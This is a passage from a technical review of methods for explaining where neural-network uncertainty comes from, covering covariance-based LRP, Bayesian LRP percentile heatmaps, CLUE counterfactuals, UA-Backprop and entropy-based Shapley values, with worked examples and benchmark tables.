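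Ordinary LRP fails in a different way. To apply it to $s^2$, Bley and colleagues add a final layer that computes $(y_m - \bar{y})^2$ for each member and averages the results. LRP then divides each member's share of the variance among the features in proportion to their contributions to $y_m$, so it shows what makes the predictions large rather than what makes them differ. For the house, the basic rule attributes 127% of the variance to the floor area and −27% to the age, even though the three models agree completely about the floor area. Both covariance summaries attribute all of the variance to the age.

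The diagonal has its own weakness, which is clearest at $(2, 2)$. Both members predict 6 there, so $s^2 = 0$. Their scores are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums are $(0, 0)$, but the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. A heatmap of the diagonal would show two sources of uncertainty even though the members agree exactly on the prediction.

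For linear members without biases, a diagonal entry is the variance that would remain if every other feature were zero. This is somewhat useful at $(2, 2)$, where the members agree only because two disagreements happen to cancel, and changing either feature would make them disagree. But the diagonal entries aren't shares of $s^2$. At $(3, 2)$ they add up to 13 times $s^2$.

The diagonal has a second interpretation, which the next section covers. Researchers usually read the variance of relevance scores as uncertainty about the explanation, as Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) bases a measure of that uncertainty on the sum of the diagonal.

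### The feature-flipping benchmark

Bley and colleagues tested the methods on seven tabular datasets. The prediction targets included house prices in California, wine quality, the release years of songs, bicycle rentals in Seoul and electricity prices in France. Each ensemble had ten networks, all trained on the same data, with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 ReLU neurons.

The researchers applied feature flipping to the 100 test cases with the highest uncertainty and tracked $s^2$. They replaced each removed feature with a value drawn from its estimated distribution given the remaining features, which should keep the inputs more realistic than a fixed value would. They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten random variants of a single network, each with 10% of its neurons switched off. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over the seven datasets, and lower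 values are better.

| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, column sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, column sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

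The diagonal of CovLRP did best on average in both tests, and sensitivity analysis did worst by a wide margin. The diagonal's advantage over ordinary LRP was much smaller, at about 7% for the ensembles and 11% for dropout, but it was consistent. The diagonal beat ordinary LRP on all seven datasets with ensembles, and with dropout it won on six and tied on the seventh.

The overall ranking had exceptions. On kin8nm, a dataset about a simulated robot arm, Shapley sampling did best for the ensemble (0.357), followed by the column sums of CovLRP (0.372) and its diagonal (0.375). With dropout, the diagonal of CovGI did slightly better than that of CovLRP on the Seoul bicycle data (0.584 against 0.594). Bley and colleagues built one ensemble per dataset, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

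The averages also help separate the effect of the covariance from that of the underlying explanation. With ensembles, replacing gradient × input with the diagonal of CovGI lowered the area from 0.338 to 0.291, and replacing it with ordinary LRP, which uses no covariance, lowered it to 0.288. Making both changes lowered it to 0.269. Choosing a good explanation method for the individual networks therefore mattered about as much as using covariances. Bley and colleagues attribute LRP's advantage to its greater robustness, which is plausible because independent noise in the members' scores adds directly to the variances on the diagonal.

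The column sums of CovGI scored almost the same as gradient × input in both tests, as expected from the algebra. Biases can account for the remaining differences, since the two rankings are identical in a network without biases.

The diagonal did better than the column sums even though it ignores every interaction. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because interactions describe only the neighbourhood of the original input, so they become unreliable as the test removes more features and the altered input moves away. A diagonal entry depends less on the values of the other features, so it remains useful for longer.

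The test also hides the diagonal's weakness in two ways. Feature flipping uses only the ranking of the features, so it doesn't penalise scores with the wrong total. The test also covers only the 100 most uncertain cases, which exclude inputs like $(2, 2)$, where large disagreements cancel and the diagonal is most misleading. The benchmark is good evidence that the diagonal can rank the features of very uncertain predictions, but not that the size of its scores is meaningful.

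Flipping is also harder to interpret for uncertainty than for a class score. In the two-member ensemble at $(3, 2)$, setting $x_1$ to zero raises $s^2$ from 0.25 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it to 2.25. Because the uncertainty rises whichever input is removed first, even a perfect explanation would appear to fail at that step.

### Finding what the training data lack

High uncertainty often arises because an input contains something that was missing from the training data. If an attribution can identify the missing feature, it tells developers what data to collect. Bley and colleagues tested this with CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, by withholding a feature deliberately:

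1. Train five VGG-16 networks to classify faces as male or female, leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses.
2. Copy the ensemble and train the copy further on the omitted photographs.
3. Among test photographs with eyeglasses, select the 100 whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training.
4. Compute the diagonal of CovLRP for both ensembles, and use hand-labelled outlines to add up the scores within each part of the picture.

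They repeated the procedure with hats. The extra training raised the accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. The omitted feature was a main source of the attributed uncertainty in the original ensembles, but the uncertainty attributed to it fell considerably after the extra training.

This experiment has a reasonably clear correct answer, which is rare in tests of uncertainty attribution. The two ensembles differ only in the extra training, so a large fall in uncertainty is probably related to the eyeglasses or the hat. But step 3 favours a clear result by leaving out photographs where the extra training made little difference. The experiment shows that CovLRP can find a gap in the training data under favourable conditions. It did not include any other attribution method, so ordinary LRP or sensitivity analysis might have found the gap too.

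### German electricity prices

The other case study used all of CovLRP's output, including the interactions. Bley and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on data from 2019 to predict the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany, then explained the networks' disagreement in February 2020. The inputs were the prices of the previous 48 hours and 48 hourly values each for renewable production and electricity demand, half past values and half forecasts for the next day.

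The inputs needed a transformation first. Like gradient × input, the γ rule ignores features coded as zero, so an average amount of wind power, which is zero in standardised data, could never count as a source of uncertainty. Bley and colleagues therefore replaced each input $x$ by four numbers before training:

$$x \mapsto (1 - x,\; 1 + x,\; 2 - x,\; 2 + x).$$

An average value now becomes $(1, 1, 2, 2)$, and no value of $x$ makes all four numbers zero.

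This solves the problem of zeros but can report disagreement when the networks agree. Suppose one network computes $(1 + x) - 1$ and another computes $1 - (1 - x)$. Both outputs equal $x$, so the networks always agree. At $x = 0$, however, gradient × input gives the feature a score of 1 in the first network and −1 in the second, and the covariance method assigns it a variance of 1. The biases, −1 in the first network and 1 in the second, offset these scores but get no score themselves. This is an extreme case, but networks that start from different random weights can divide a feature's effect among the four copies differently. Some of the attributed uncertainty could then come from how the networks represent the function instead of from different predictions.

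The study looked closely at 9 to 11 February, when a storm named Sabine brought extremely high wind power production. To make the interactions readable, Bley and colleagues considered only values from the same hour and grouped them into six-hour blocks. They also divided the covariances by the sizes of the diagonal terms, which turns them into correlations. The attributions showed several patterns:

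- Past prices contributed to the uncertainty when they were negative.
- Renewable production contributed strongly, especially at night.
- Demand contributed when it dipped, at night and at the weekend.
- Around midnight, high renewable production and low demand interacted to raise the uncertainty further.

The interaction led Bley and colleagues to suspect that the important quantity was residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. They checked this for all of February and found that uncertainty tended to be higher when residual demand was lower. The combined contribution of demand and renewable production was also consistently high when residual demand was lowest. There is an economic reason to expect this. When wind and sun cover most of the demand, fossil power plants have to reduce their output, which is expensive. Some operators prefer to sell below cost instead, so prices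 become less closely tied to supply. Bley and colleagues warn that price models based on demand and supply may become less accurate as renewable production grows.

The networks may also have disagreed because they had seen few days with negative prices during training, whether or not prices on such days are inherently harder to predict. According to SMARD (2020), the German regulator's electricity data service, day-ahead prices were negative for 84 hours in February 2020, compared with 9 hours in February 2019, which was in the training year. The lowest price was −€32.14 per megawatt-hour in February 2020 and −€4.09 a year earlier.

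Bley and colleagues model price volatility with the disagreement rather than with a network that predicts volatility directly, which may be overconfident on unfamiliar data. But volatility that remains however much data one collects is aleatoric uncertainty, and Iversen, Witzke and colleagues say in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2023) that the covariance method cannot explain this kind of uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, similarly cautions against reading the spread of an ensemble as the total uncertainty. An ensemble's members can also converge to similar solutions and agree closely on a wrong prediction. Then $s^2$ is small and CovLRP has almost nothing to attribute, even if the error is large.

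## Uncertainty about the relevance scores themselves

The spread of relevance scores across several models can also show how far to trust the explanation of a prediction, which is different from showing which features make the prediction uncertain. In the house-price example, age accounts for all of the models' disagreement, but it lowers the predicted price in every model. A user can therefore be confident about the direction of its effect, but not the size.

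Explanation uncertainty is how much a prediction's relevance scores vary across plausible models. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the explanation as a random variable, because each sampled network produces its own heatmap.

### Percentile heatmaps

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, introduced Bayesian LRP, which has three steps:

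1. Sample many networks, typically 100, from a probability distribution over the weights.
2. Run LRP on the same input in each network.
3. For each pixel separately, sort the scores and report percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th.

Suppose that in the running example the sampled slopes at $(3, 2)$ average $(2, 1)$, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.5 and 1. Under gradient × input, the score of $x_1$ is 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the score of $x_2$ is 2 with a standard deviation of 2.

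| Percentile | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 3.53 | −1.29 |
| 25th | 4.99 | 0.65 |
| 50th | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 75th | 7.01 | 3.35 |
| 95th | 8.47 | 5.29 |

If a feature's score is positive at the 5th percentile, as it is for $x_1$, it is positive in at least 95% of the sampled networks. The score of $x_2$ is positive in 84% of them, so its sign is less certain. If a pixel's score is positive at the 95th percentile but not at the 75th, between 5% and 25% of the networks give it a positive score, which indicates evidence for the class, and the rest give it a zero or negative score. In one photograph that VGG-16 classified as "castle", ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to a lamppost as well as the castle. The lamppost's relevance was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, while the castle's was positive at both.

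A percentile heatmap usually doesn't belong to any one network, because each pixel's value can come from a different sample. Its scores also don't add up to a typical output. In the table, the 5th percentiles sum to 2.2, but only 5% of the sampled networks have scores that sum to less than 3.9. Bykov and colleagues also rescale each heatmap so that its largest positive score becomes 1, so the colours don't show that scores at the 5th percentile are smaller.

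### Where the sampled networks come from

The ideal distribution to sample from is the posterior, which favours weights $W$ that fit the training data $D$ and that seemed plausible beforehand:

$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\, p(W)}{p(D)}.$$

Computing $p(D)$ requires an integral over all possible weights, which is intractable for neural networks, so researchers sample from an approximation. Two approximations work on networks already trained in the ordinary way.

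Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on while computing the explanations. In the running example, switching off $h_1$ changes the gradient × input scores from $(6, 2)$ to $(3, 4)$, and switching off $h_2$ changes them to $(3, -2)$ (ignoring the usual rescaling of the remaining neurons). The sign of $x_2$'s score therefore depends on which neuron is switched off. The method needs a network with dropout layers, and the dropout rate affects the spread of the scores.

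The Laplace approximation draws weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The variance is small where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit. If the training loss near a trained weight of 2 is $50(w - 2)^2$, its second derivative is 100, so the sampled weights have a variance of 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With many weights, the covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.

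Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, applied the method to a network that recognises disturbances in mains voltage. They needed one pass over the training data and no retraining. They also had to choose two constants that set the size of the variance, and did so by matching the sampled networks' accuracy and entropy to those of the trained network. The width of the resulting spread therefore depends on this tuning as well as the data.

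The relevance of each stretch of the signal was the fall in the class probability when that stretch was replaced with zeros. The share of relevance inside the disturbance was 67.1% for the ordinary explanation. At the 5th percentile, it was 69.1% with Laplace sampling, 65.4% with dropout and 64.2% with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Laplace sampling covers only networks close to one trained network, so its higher share doesn't make it the best measure of explanation uncertainty. Separate training runs can produce networks that rely on different parts of the signal, and these differences are real uncertainty about the explanation, even if they make the combined heatmap less sharp.

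### Tests of the percentile heatmaps

In the 2020 paper, Bykov and colleagues used dropout samples and pixel flipping. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the median heatmap performed similarly to ordinary LRP, while the 5th- and 25th-percentile heatmaps were better at finding the most relevant pixels. The 5th-percentile heatmap kept its advantage for roughly the first 12% of pixels removed, and it also outperformed ordinary LRP on 300 ImageNet photographs.

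These tests used the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, which in a ReLU network is practically gradient × input and just as noisy. For normally distributed scores, the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, so ranking by it moves noisy pixels down the list. This could explain the improvement, and another way of reducing noise might have worked as well. The tests didn't check whether 95% of plausible networks agree about a pixel whose 5th-percentile score is positive.

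In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) added other ways of combining the samples, the simplest of which is to average the heatmaps. They proved that for the gradient, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, averaging the explanations almost always gives the explanation of the average prediction. Users can therefore process one network at a time instead of holding all of them in memory.

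They call the 5th percentile the intersection and the 95th the union. Another map, UAI⁺, is based on how many sampled networks score a pixel above a small threshold. *Bayes-PD* (2026) uses a similar count, based on absolute scores, for 100 sampled networks that predict binding from amino-acid sequences.

Similar heatmaps can also be grouped into clusters. For one picture of trousers, the sampled heatmaps fell into seven clusters that emphasised different parts of the picture. Percentiles can't reveal such patterns because they treat each pixel separately. If half the networks rely on one leg and half on the other, the percentiles look the same as if each network relied on a random mix of pixels from both legs.

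The main test used 100 sampled heatmaps for each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. One measure was the probability that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, where 0.5 is chance. The other was the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit.

| Heatmap | Ranking: ensemble | Ranking: Laplace | Ranking: dropout | Share: ensemble | Share: Laplace | Share: dropout |
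|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | – | 0.54 | 0.53 | – | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Union (95th) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| UAI⁺ | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the object, while positive scores in the intersection almost always lie on it. The second conclusion fails for Laplace sampling, where the intersection did worse than ordinary LRP. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.41, close to what would result if about four fifths of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Perhaps no pixel stayed positive in the intersection for some images.

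The rankings for the union and the intersection are almost mirror images around 0.5. This would happen if the scores varied most between the sampled networks on the digit, since a large spread raises the 95th percentile and lowers the 5th. The union may therefore pick out the digit mainly because of this variation, not because the networks consistently score it as evidence.

### A study of ocean dynamics

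*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues, 2022) applies Bayesian LRP to a problem where physical theory suggests which features should matter. The network assigns each point of the ocean to one of six dynamical regimes, labelled A to F, which differ in the forces that dominate the circulation. An earlier study found these regimes by clustering the terms of the equations in an ocean model. The network's eight inputs are the curl of the wind stress (how strongly the wind twists the surface water), the Coriolis effect, the depth, the sea level, and the north–south and east–west slopes of the depth and the sea level.

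Clare and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network in which each weight has a normal distribution. Variational inference adjusts the means and variances during training to bring the weights' joint distribution closer to the posterior. They trained the network on data from every ocean except the Atlantic and tested it on the Atlantic, where it was 80% accurate, about the same as an earlier non-Bayesian network. They then sampled networks with fixed weights from the weight distributions and applied the ε rule to each.

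A feature's relevance was called consistent at a location if the 25th and 75th percentiles of its relevance across the sampled networks had the same sign. This test is lenient, since up to a quarter of the networks can give the feature a relevance of the opposite sign.

The spread was mostly low in regimes B and C, but in regime F it was high for the Coriolis effect and both slopes of the sea level. The relevance of the north–south slope changed from negative to positive between the two percentiles, although the network was confident in its predictions for regime F.

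The Mid-Atlantic Ridge shows a similar contrast. Where it crosses a large wind-driven current system, the relevance of every feature except depth was more uncertain than in the surrounding water. Depth's relevance was consistently and strongly negative. The network still predicted the correct regime at the ridge with high certainty, so the sampled networks gave the same answer but differed in how much each feature contributed to it. Clare and colleagues suggest that the network identifies the ridge but gives depth the wrong weight there, and that predictions at the ridge should rely more on the slope of the sea level. The negative scores alone don't show that the weight is wrong, because a feature can correctly count as evidence against a regime that other evidence supports.

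Theory supports some of the scores. In the wind-driven current system, the score for wind curl was strongly positive, as expected, but the score for the Coriolis effect was strongly negative, although theory suggests that it should help.

### The same variance, read in two ways

The diagonal entries of CovLRP's covariance matrix are the variances of each feature's score across sampled networks, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. For the two-member ensemble at $(3, 2)$, with scores of $(6, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, both methods give a variance of 2.25 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

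The numbers match only if both calculations use the same networks, the same output and scores on the same scale. Rescaling each heatmap by its own maximum, as is common for display, breaks the match. The scores above become $(1, 0.33)$ and $(0.75, 1)$, with variances of 0.016 for $x_1$ and 0.11 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ now appears more uncertain.

The variance of the relevance scores can be read as an attribution of predictive uncertainty only if that uncertainty is measured as the variance of the predictions, rather than their entropy. Schiller and colleagues add that the explanation method must satisfy conservation and be linear in the output, meaning that the explanation of a sum of outputs is the sum of their explanations. It must also be deterministic, since a method that relies on random sampling, such as LIME, adds variance of its own. If a classifier's relevance scores start from the logit,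 their variance relates to the variance of the logit, not of the probability.

Even when all these conditions hold, the two readings can lead to different conclusions. As the previous section showed, the two members make the same prediction at $(2, 2)$, yet both diagonal entries are 1. These entries correctly measure the members' disagreement about the explanation, but there is no predictive uncertainty to attribute.

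The reverse mismatch arises when many small variations in the scores occur together. Suppose each of 100 features has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and all the scores rise and fall together. Every feature's score is clearly positive at the 5th percentile, so the explanation looks reliable. But the prediction has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Of its variance of 100, the diagonal entries account for only 1, and the interactions between features account for the other 99.

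If a feature such as the age of the house accounts for a large share of the predictive uncertainty, the user may need more training data for it. Explanation uncertainty instead helps the user decide which statements about the model to avoid.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the spread of the explanations contains information that the predictive uncertainty lacks. They tested how well each measure separated unusual signals from ordinary ones, again with 0.5 as chance. For signals with a mains frequency of 47 or 52 hertz instead of 50, the entropy of the prediction scored 0.73 and 0.80, while the width between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the explanation scored 0.54 and 0.48. For recordings from a real power network, the entropy scored 0.61 and the width 0.73. The sets were small, at 104 to 150 signals each, and the explanations came from occlusion rather than LRP.

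### What the samples leave out

More samples cannot correct a poor approximation of the posterior. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations under the exact posterior and $Q$ the distribution under the approximation. Chen and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error of an average over $S$ samples is at most

$$W_1(P, Q) + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}},$$

where $W_1$ is a distance between the two distributions and $D$ is the largest possible distance between two explanations. With $D = 1$ and 95% confidence, raising $S$ from 100 to 10,000 lowers the second term from 0.14 to 0.014. The first term stays the same, and it is generally unknown because nobody can compute $P$. Similarly, with 100 samples, the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains a new sampled score about 90% of the time, but only if the new sample comes from the same approximation.

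The sampled networks also share whatever they learned from their training data. Bykov and colleagues trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and computed relevance scores for a horse photograph with a watermark. The watermark's relevance was positive even at the 5th percentile across the sampled networks. This is strong evidence that these networks use the watermark, but it doesn't make the watermark a valid sign of a horse. The networks were all dropout variants of one trained network, so their agreement also doesn't show that a new training run would learn the same shortcut.

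An attribution rule can also make the same error in every network. Gradient × input always gives a score of zero to a pixel coded as zero, so the pixel's relevance appears perfectly certain even if the network relies on the gap that contains it. Under the z⁺ rule no score can be negative, so a positive 5th percentile doesn't show whether the networks agree that a feature supports the class.

The ocean study shows how much the rule can matter. Clare and colleagues also computed exact SHAP values for the sampled networks, and the typical sign differed from LRP's in 6 of the 42 combinations of regime and feature they compared. They conclude that the methods generally agree and attribute many of the differences to what each method measures. In regime C, however, LRP scored the sea level and its east–west slope as irrelevant, while SHAP gave both strongly positive values, and each result varied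 little across the samples. They suggest that the wind curl has such a large weight in this regime that LRP's other scores are close to zero by comparison, although the output still responds to those features. A user who had run only one of the methods would have seen little variation in these scores and could not have detected the disagreement.

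## Other uncertainty attributions and how they compare

CovLRP divides up the variance of several networks' predictions. Other methods explain entropy, a variance that the network itself predicts, or the width of a prediction interval. Another approach looks for a similar input about which the model would be more certain, instead of dividing up the uncertainty.

### Searching for a more certain input

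Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, call their method Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). It searches for an altered input, the counterfactual, and the explanation is the difference between the counterfactual and the original. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(\mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z),\, x\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $\mu(z)$ is the candidate, $\mathcal{H}$ is the model's uncertainty about the candidate and $d$ is the distance between the two. In the main experiments, $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. For regression, $\mathcal{H}$ is the standard deviation of the prediction.

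In the two-member ensemble from the section on CovLRP, the standard deviation is 0.5 at $(3, 2)$ and zero wherever $x_1 = x_2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inputs $(2, 2)$, $(3, 3)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$ are equally good counterfactuals for $(3, 2)$, each with a loss of 0.1, so the explanation can mark $x_1$, $x_2$ or both. To handle this, Antorán and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and show the different results.

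In an image, many tiny pixel changes can lower the uncertainty without making the picture any clearer. CLUE avoids this by searching through the codes $z$ of a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses inputs into short codes and decodes them again. Every candidate is therefore a decoded input that resembles the training data. CLUE requires training this extra network and running a separate search of up to 35 steps for every explanation.

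The autoencoder can also distort the result. Antorán and colleagues found that encoding and decoding an uncertain digit with a weak autoencoder alone considerably lowered the classifier's uncertainty. The explanation then includes details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not the classifier was unsure about them.

"Getting a CLUE" also tested whether CLUE helps people predict a model's uncertainty. Participants saw one example about which the model was uncertain and one about which it was certain, then judged whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions in each version of the survey. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain example, 62% when a person had chosen it, 62% when it was random, and 53% when it came from a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty. This is good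 evidence that a realistic counterfactual is more useful than a gradient step, at least for the two small tabular datasets in the survey.

### Sending entropy back to the pixels

A classifier's uncertainty is often measured by the entropy of its class probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average probabilities is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves their disagreement, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, treat as the epistemic part. Their method, UA-Backprop, passes any of these quantities back to the pixels in three steps:

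1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. If member $s$ gives class $i$ the probability $g_i^s$, and $\bar{g}_i$ is the average over $S$ members, the class's share of the epistemic part is $-\bar{g}_i \log \bar{g}_i + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s g_i^s \log g_i^s$.
2. Within each member, divide each class's share among the logits, using coefficients that come from the slopes of the softmax and add up to 1.
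3. Divide each logit's share among the pixels in proportion to a heatmap for that logit, then average over the members.

Suppose two members give the probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The epistemic part is about 0.10, and the less likely class gets 72% of it, although the members differ by 0.4 on both classes.

The pixel scores always add up to the uncertainty because the coefficients in step 2 and the heatmaps in step 3 each add up to 1. The total is therefore no evidence that the shares are right. The softmax applied to the heatmaps also gives every pixel a positive share, including pixels the network ignores. A temperature setting determines how concentrated the shares are, and Wang and colleagues used different settings for grey-scale and colour images.

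UA-Backprop was tested with ensembles of five networks on four image datasets. The test blurred up to 5% of the pixels in the most uncertain images, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over the datasets and two limits on the number of blurred pixels, the fall was 61% for UA-Backprop, 54–58% for five gradient-based alternatives and 39–40% for two versions of CLUE. Blur IG, a variant of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, did better than UA-Backprop on two of the four datasets. The test is also a poor fit for CLUE, since blurring can't add a missing stroke to a digit.

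In a second test, with a known answer, Wang and colleagues replaced a small patch of each image with the matching patch of another image, then used the scores to locate it. UA-Backprop found the patch in 26% of cases on average, compared with 23% for the best alternative and 11% for the plain gradient. Its clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.46 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.43 for CLUE.

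In 2023, Wang and colleagues saw no direct way to extend LRP to uncertainty, because LRP explains an output's value rather than its variation. CovLRP later addressed this by applying LRP to each ensemble member separately.

### Shapley values of entropy

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example in which explaining the prediction doesn't explain its uncertainty. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to $X$ and none of it to $Z$, even though $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

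Their remedy is to keep the Shapley formula, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known, but to apply it to entropy. There is more than one way to define the entropy when only a subset $S$ of the features is known:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $v_H$ is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the features in $S$, and $v_{H^*}$ is the uncertainty of someone who knows every feature, averaged over the possible values of the features outside $S$.

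In the example, the entropy given both features is $\log Z$ plus a constant, and $\log Z$ averages $-1$. Under $v_{H^*}$, $Z$ therefore gets a score of $1 + \log z$ and $X$ gets zero. At $z = 0.9$ the score is 0.89, so the prediction is less certain than average, and at $z = 0.1$ the score is $-1.30$, so it is more certain. Under $v_H$, $X$ always gets a negative score, because knowing $X$ narrows down $Y$. Both sets of scores are correct, but users have to know which one the software computes.

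Watson and colleagues prove that adding a feature to a given subset leaves $v_H$ unchanged for every input exactly when the feature carries no further information about $Y$. The method works with any model that estimates its own uncertainty, and it needs no labels for the inputs it explains. Its main drawback is that the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so large inputs require approximations.

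When a model predicts several numbers at once, explaining the uncertainty of each one separately misses the correlation between their errors, a problem that Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) address in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. Suppose a model forecasts the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m., each with a variance of 1. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the joint entropy is 0.83 lower than if they were independent, because knowing one temperature makes the other much less uncertain. A feature that changes only this correlation gets a score of zero if each hour is explained separately. The covariance method also misses this feature's effect when it adds up the matrices for several outputs, because it then explains only the sum of the separate variances.

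Koenen and colleagues therefore compute Shapley values at three levels, following the $v_{H^*}$ approach:

- the entropy of each output by itself, $H(Y_t \mid x)$;
- the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, $H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, x)$;
- the entropy of all outputs together, $H(Y \mid x)$.

A feature's scores for the entropy of each output, given the earlier outputs, add up to its score for the joint entropy. Subtracting this joint score from the sum of the feature's scores for each output alone shows how much it changes the dependence between outputs. In a test on artificial data, a feature that controlled only the correlation scored zero for each output separately but had the strongest influence on the dependence.

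This method requires the joint entropy of the outputs, in addition to the usual computation for Shapley values. Joint entropy has a simple formula for normal distributions but otherwise has to be estimated. For Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model that outputs only samples, two estimation methods gave substantially different results.

### Predicted variances and interval widths

A network can also learn to predict its own error. It then has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a log-variance $s = \log \sigma^2$, and training minimises

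$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y - \mu)^2 e^{-s} + s\right],$$

sometimes with extra terms. For a fixed $\mu$, the derivative with respect to $s$ is zero on average when $e^s$ equals the average squared error. The output $s$ therefore learns how noisy the target is for inputs of each kind.

Iversen and colleagues add a variance output to an already trained network and apply an ordinary attribution method to it. This takes little more computation than explaining a prediction, but it covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and only as well as the network has learned to estimate it. If integrated gradients is applied to the log-variance, the scores add up to the change in $\log \sigma^2$ from the reference, so a score of 0.69 means that the feature doubles the variance.

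De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, trained a network to correct the drift of a spacecraft's gyroscope. The network took in one second of readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers, which measure the spacecraft's orientation from the stars. In simulated missions, it reduced the average error in the rate of rotation by 91%.

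Integrated gradients attributed both the correction and its log-variance almost entirely to the gyroscope, especially its y-axis. When the researchers added noise, drift and signal dropouts, the predicted variance rose but the pattern of attributions hardly changed. They suggest that such explanations could help diagnose faults by showing which sensor causes the uncertainty, but the experiment doesn't yet support this because each level of disturbance combined faults in both kinds of sensor. Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks separated normal from disturbed conditions more clearly than the predicted variance did, but the researchers left the attribution of that disagreement for future work.

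Conformal prediction measures uncertainty by the width of an interval. In the simplest version, the user trains a model on part of the data, measures its absolute errors on the rest, and takes a high percentile $q$ of those errors. The interval from $\hat{f}(x) - q$ to $\hat{f}(x) + q$ contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over inputs like those in the data. This interval has the same width for every input, but adaptive versions multiply $q$ by an estimate of the local spread.

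Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, divide this width among the features. They train a separate model on each subset of features and compute its interval. Suppose the width is 100 with no features, 70 with only $x_1$, 90 with only $x_2$ and 40 with both. Shapley values attribute a reduction of 40 to $x_1$ and 20 to $x_2$, which add up to the full reduction of 60. They also use proportional Shapley values, which divide the joint effect in the ratio of the individual effects and give 45 and 15. They recommend comparing the two rankings as a check.

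With $d$ features, the exact calculation requires training $2^d$ models, or 2,048 for 11 features. Sampling 50 orders of the features reduces this to at most 550. Each width comes from a different model, so the scores measure how much the features help narrow predictions in general, not how one particular network uses its inputs.

### Eight metrics for one family of methods

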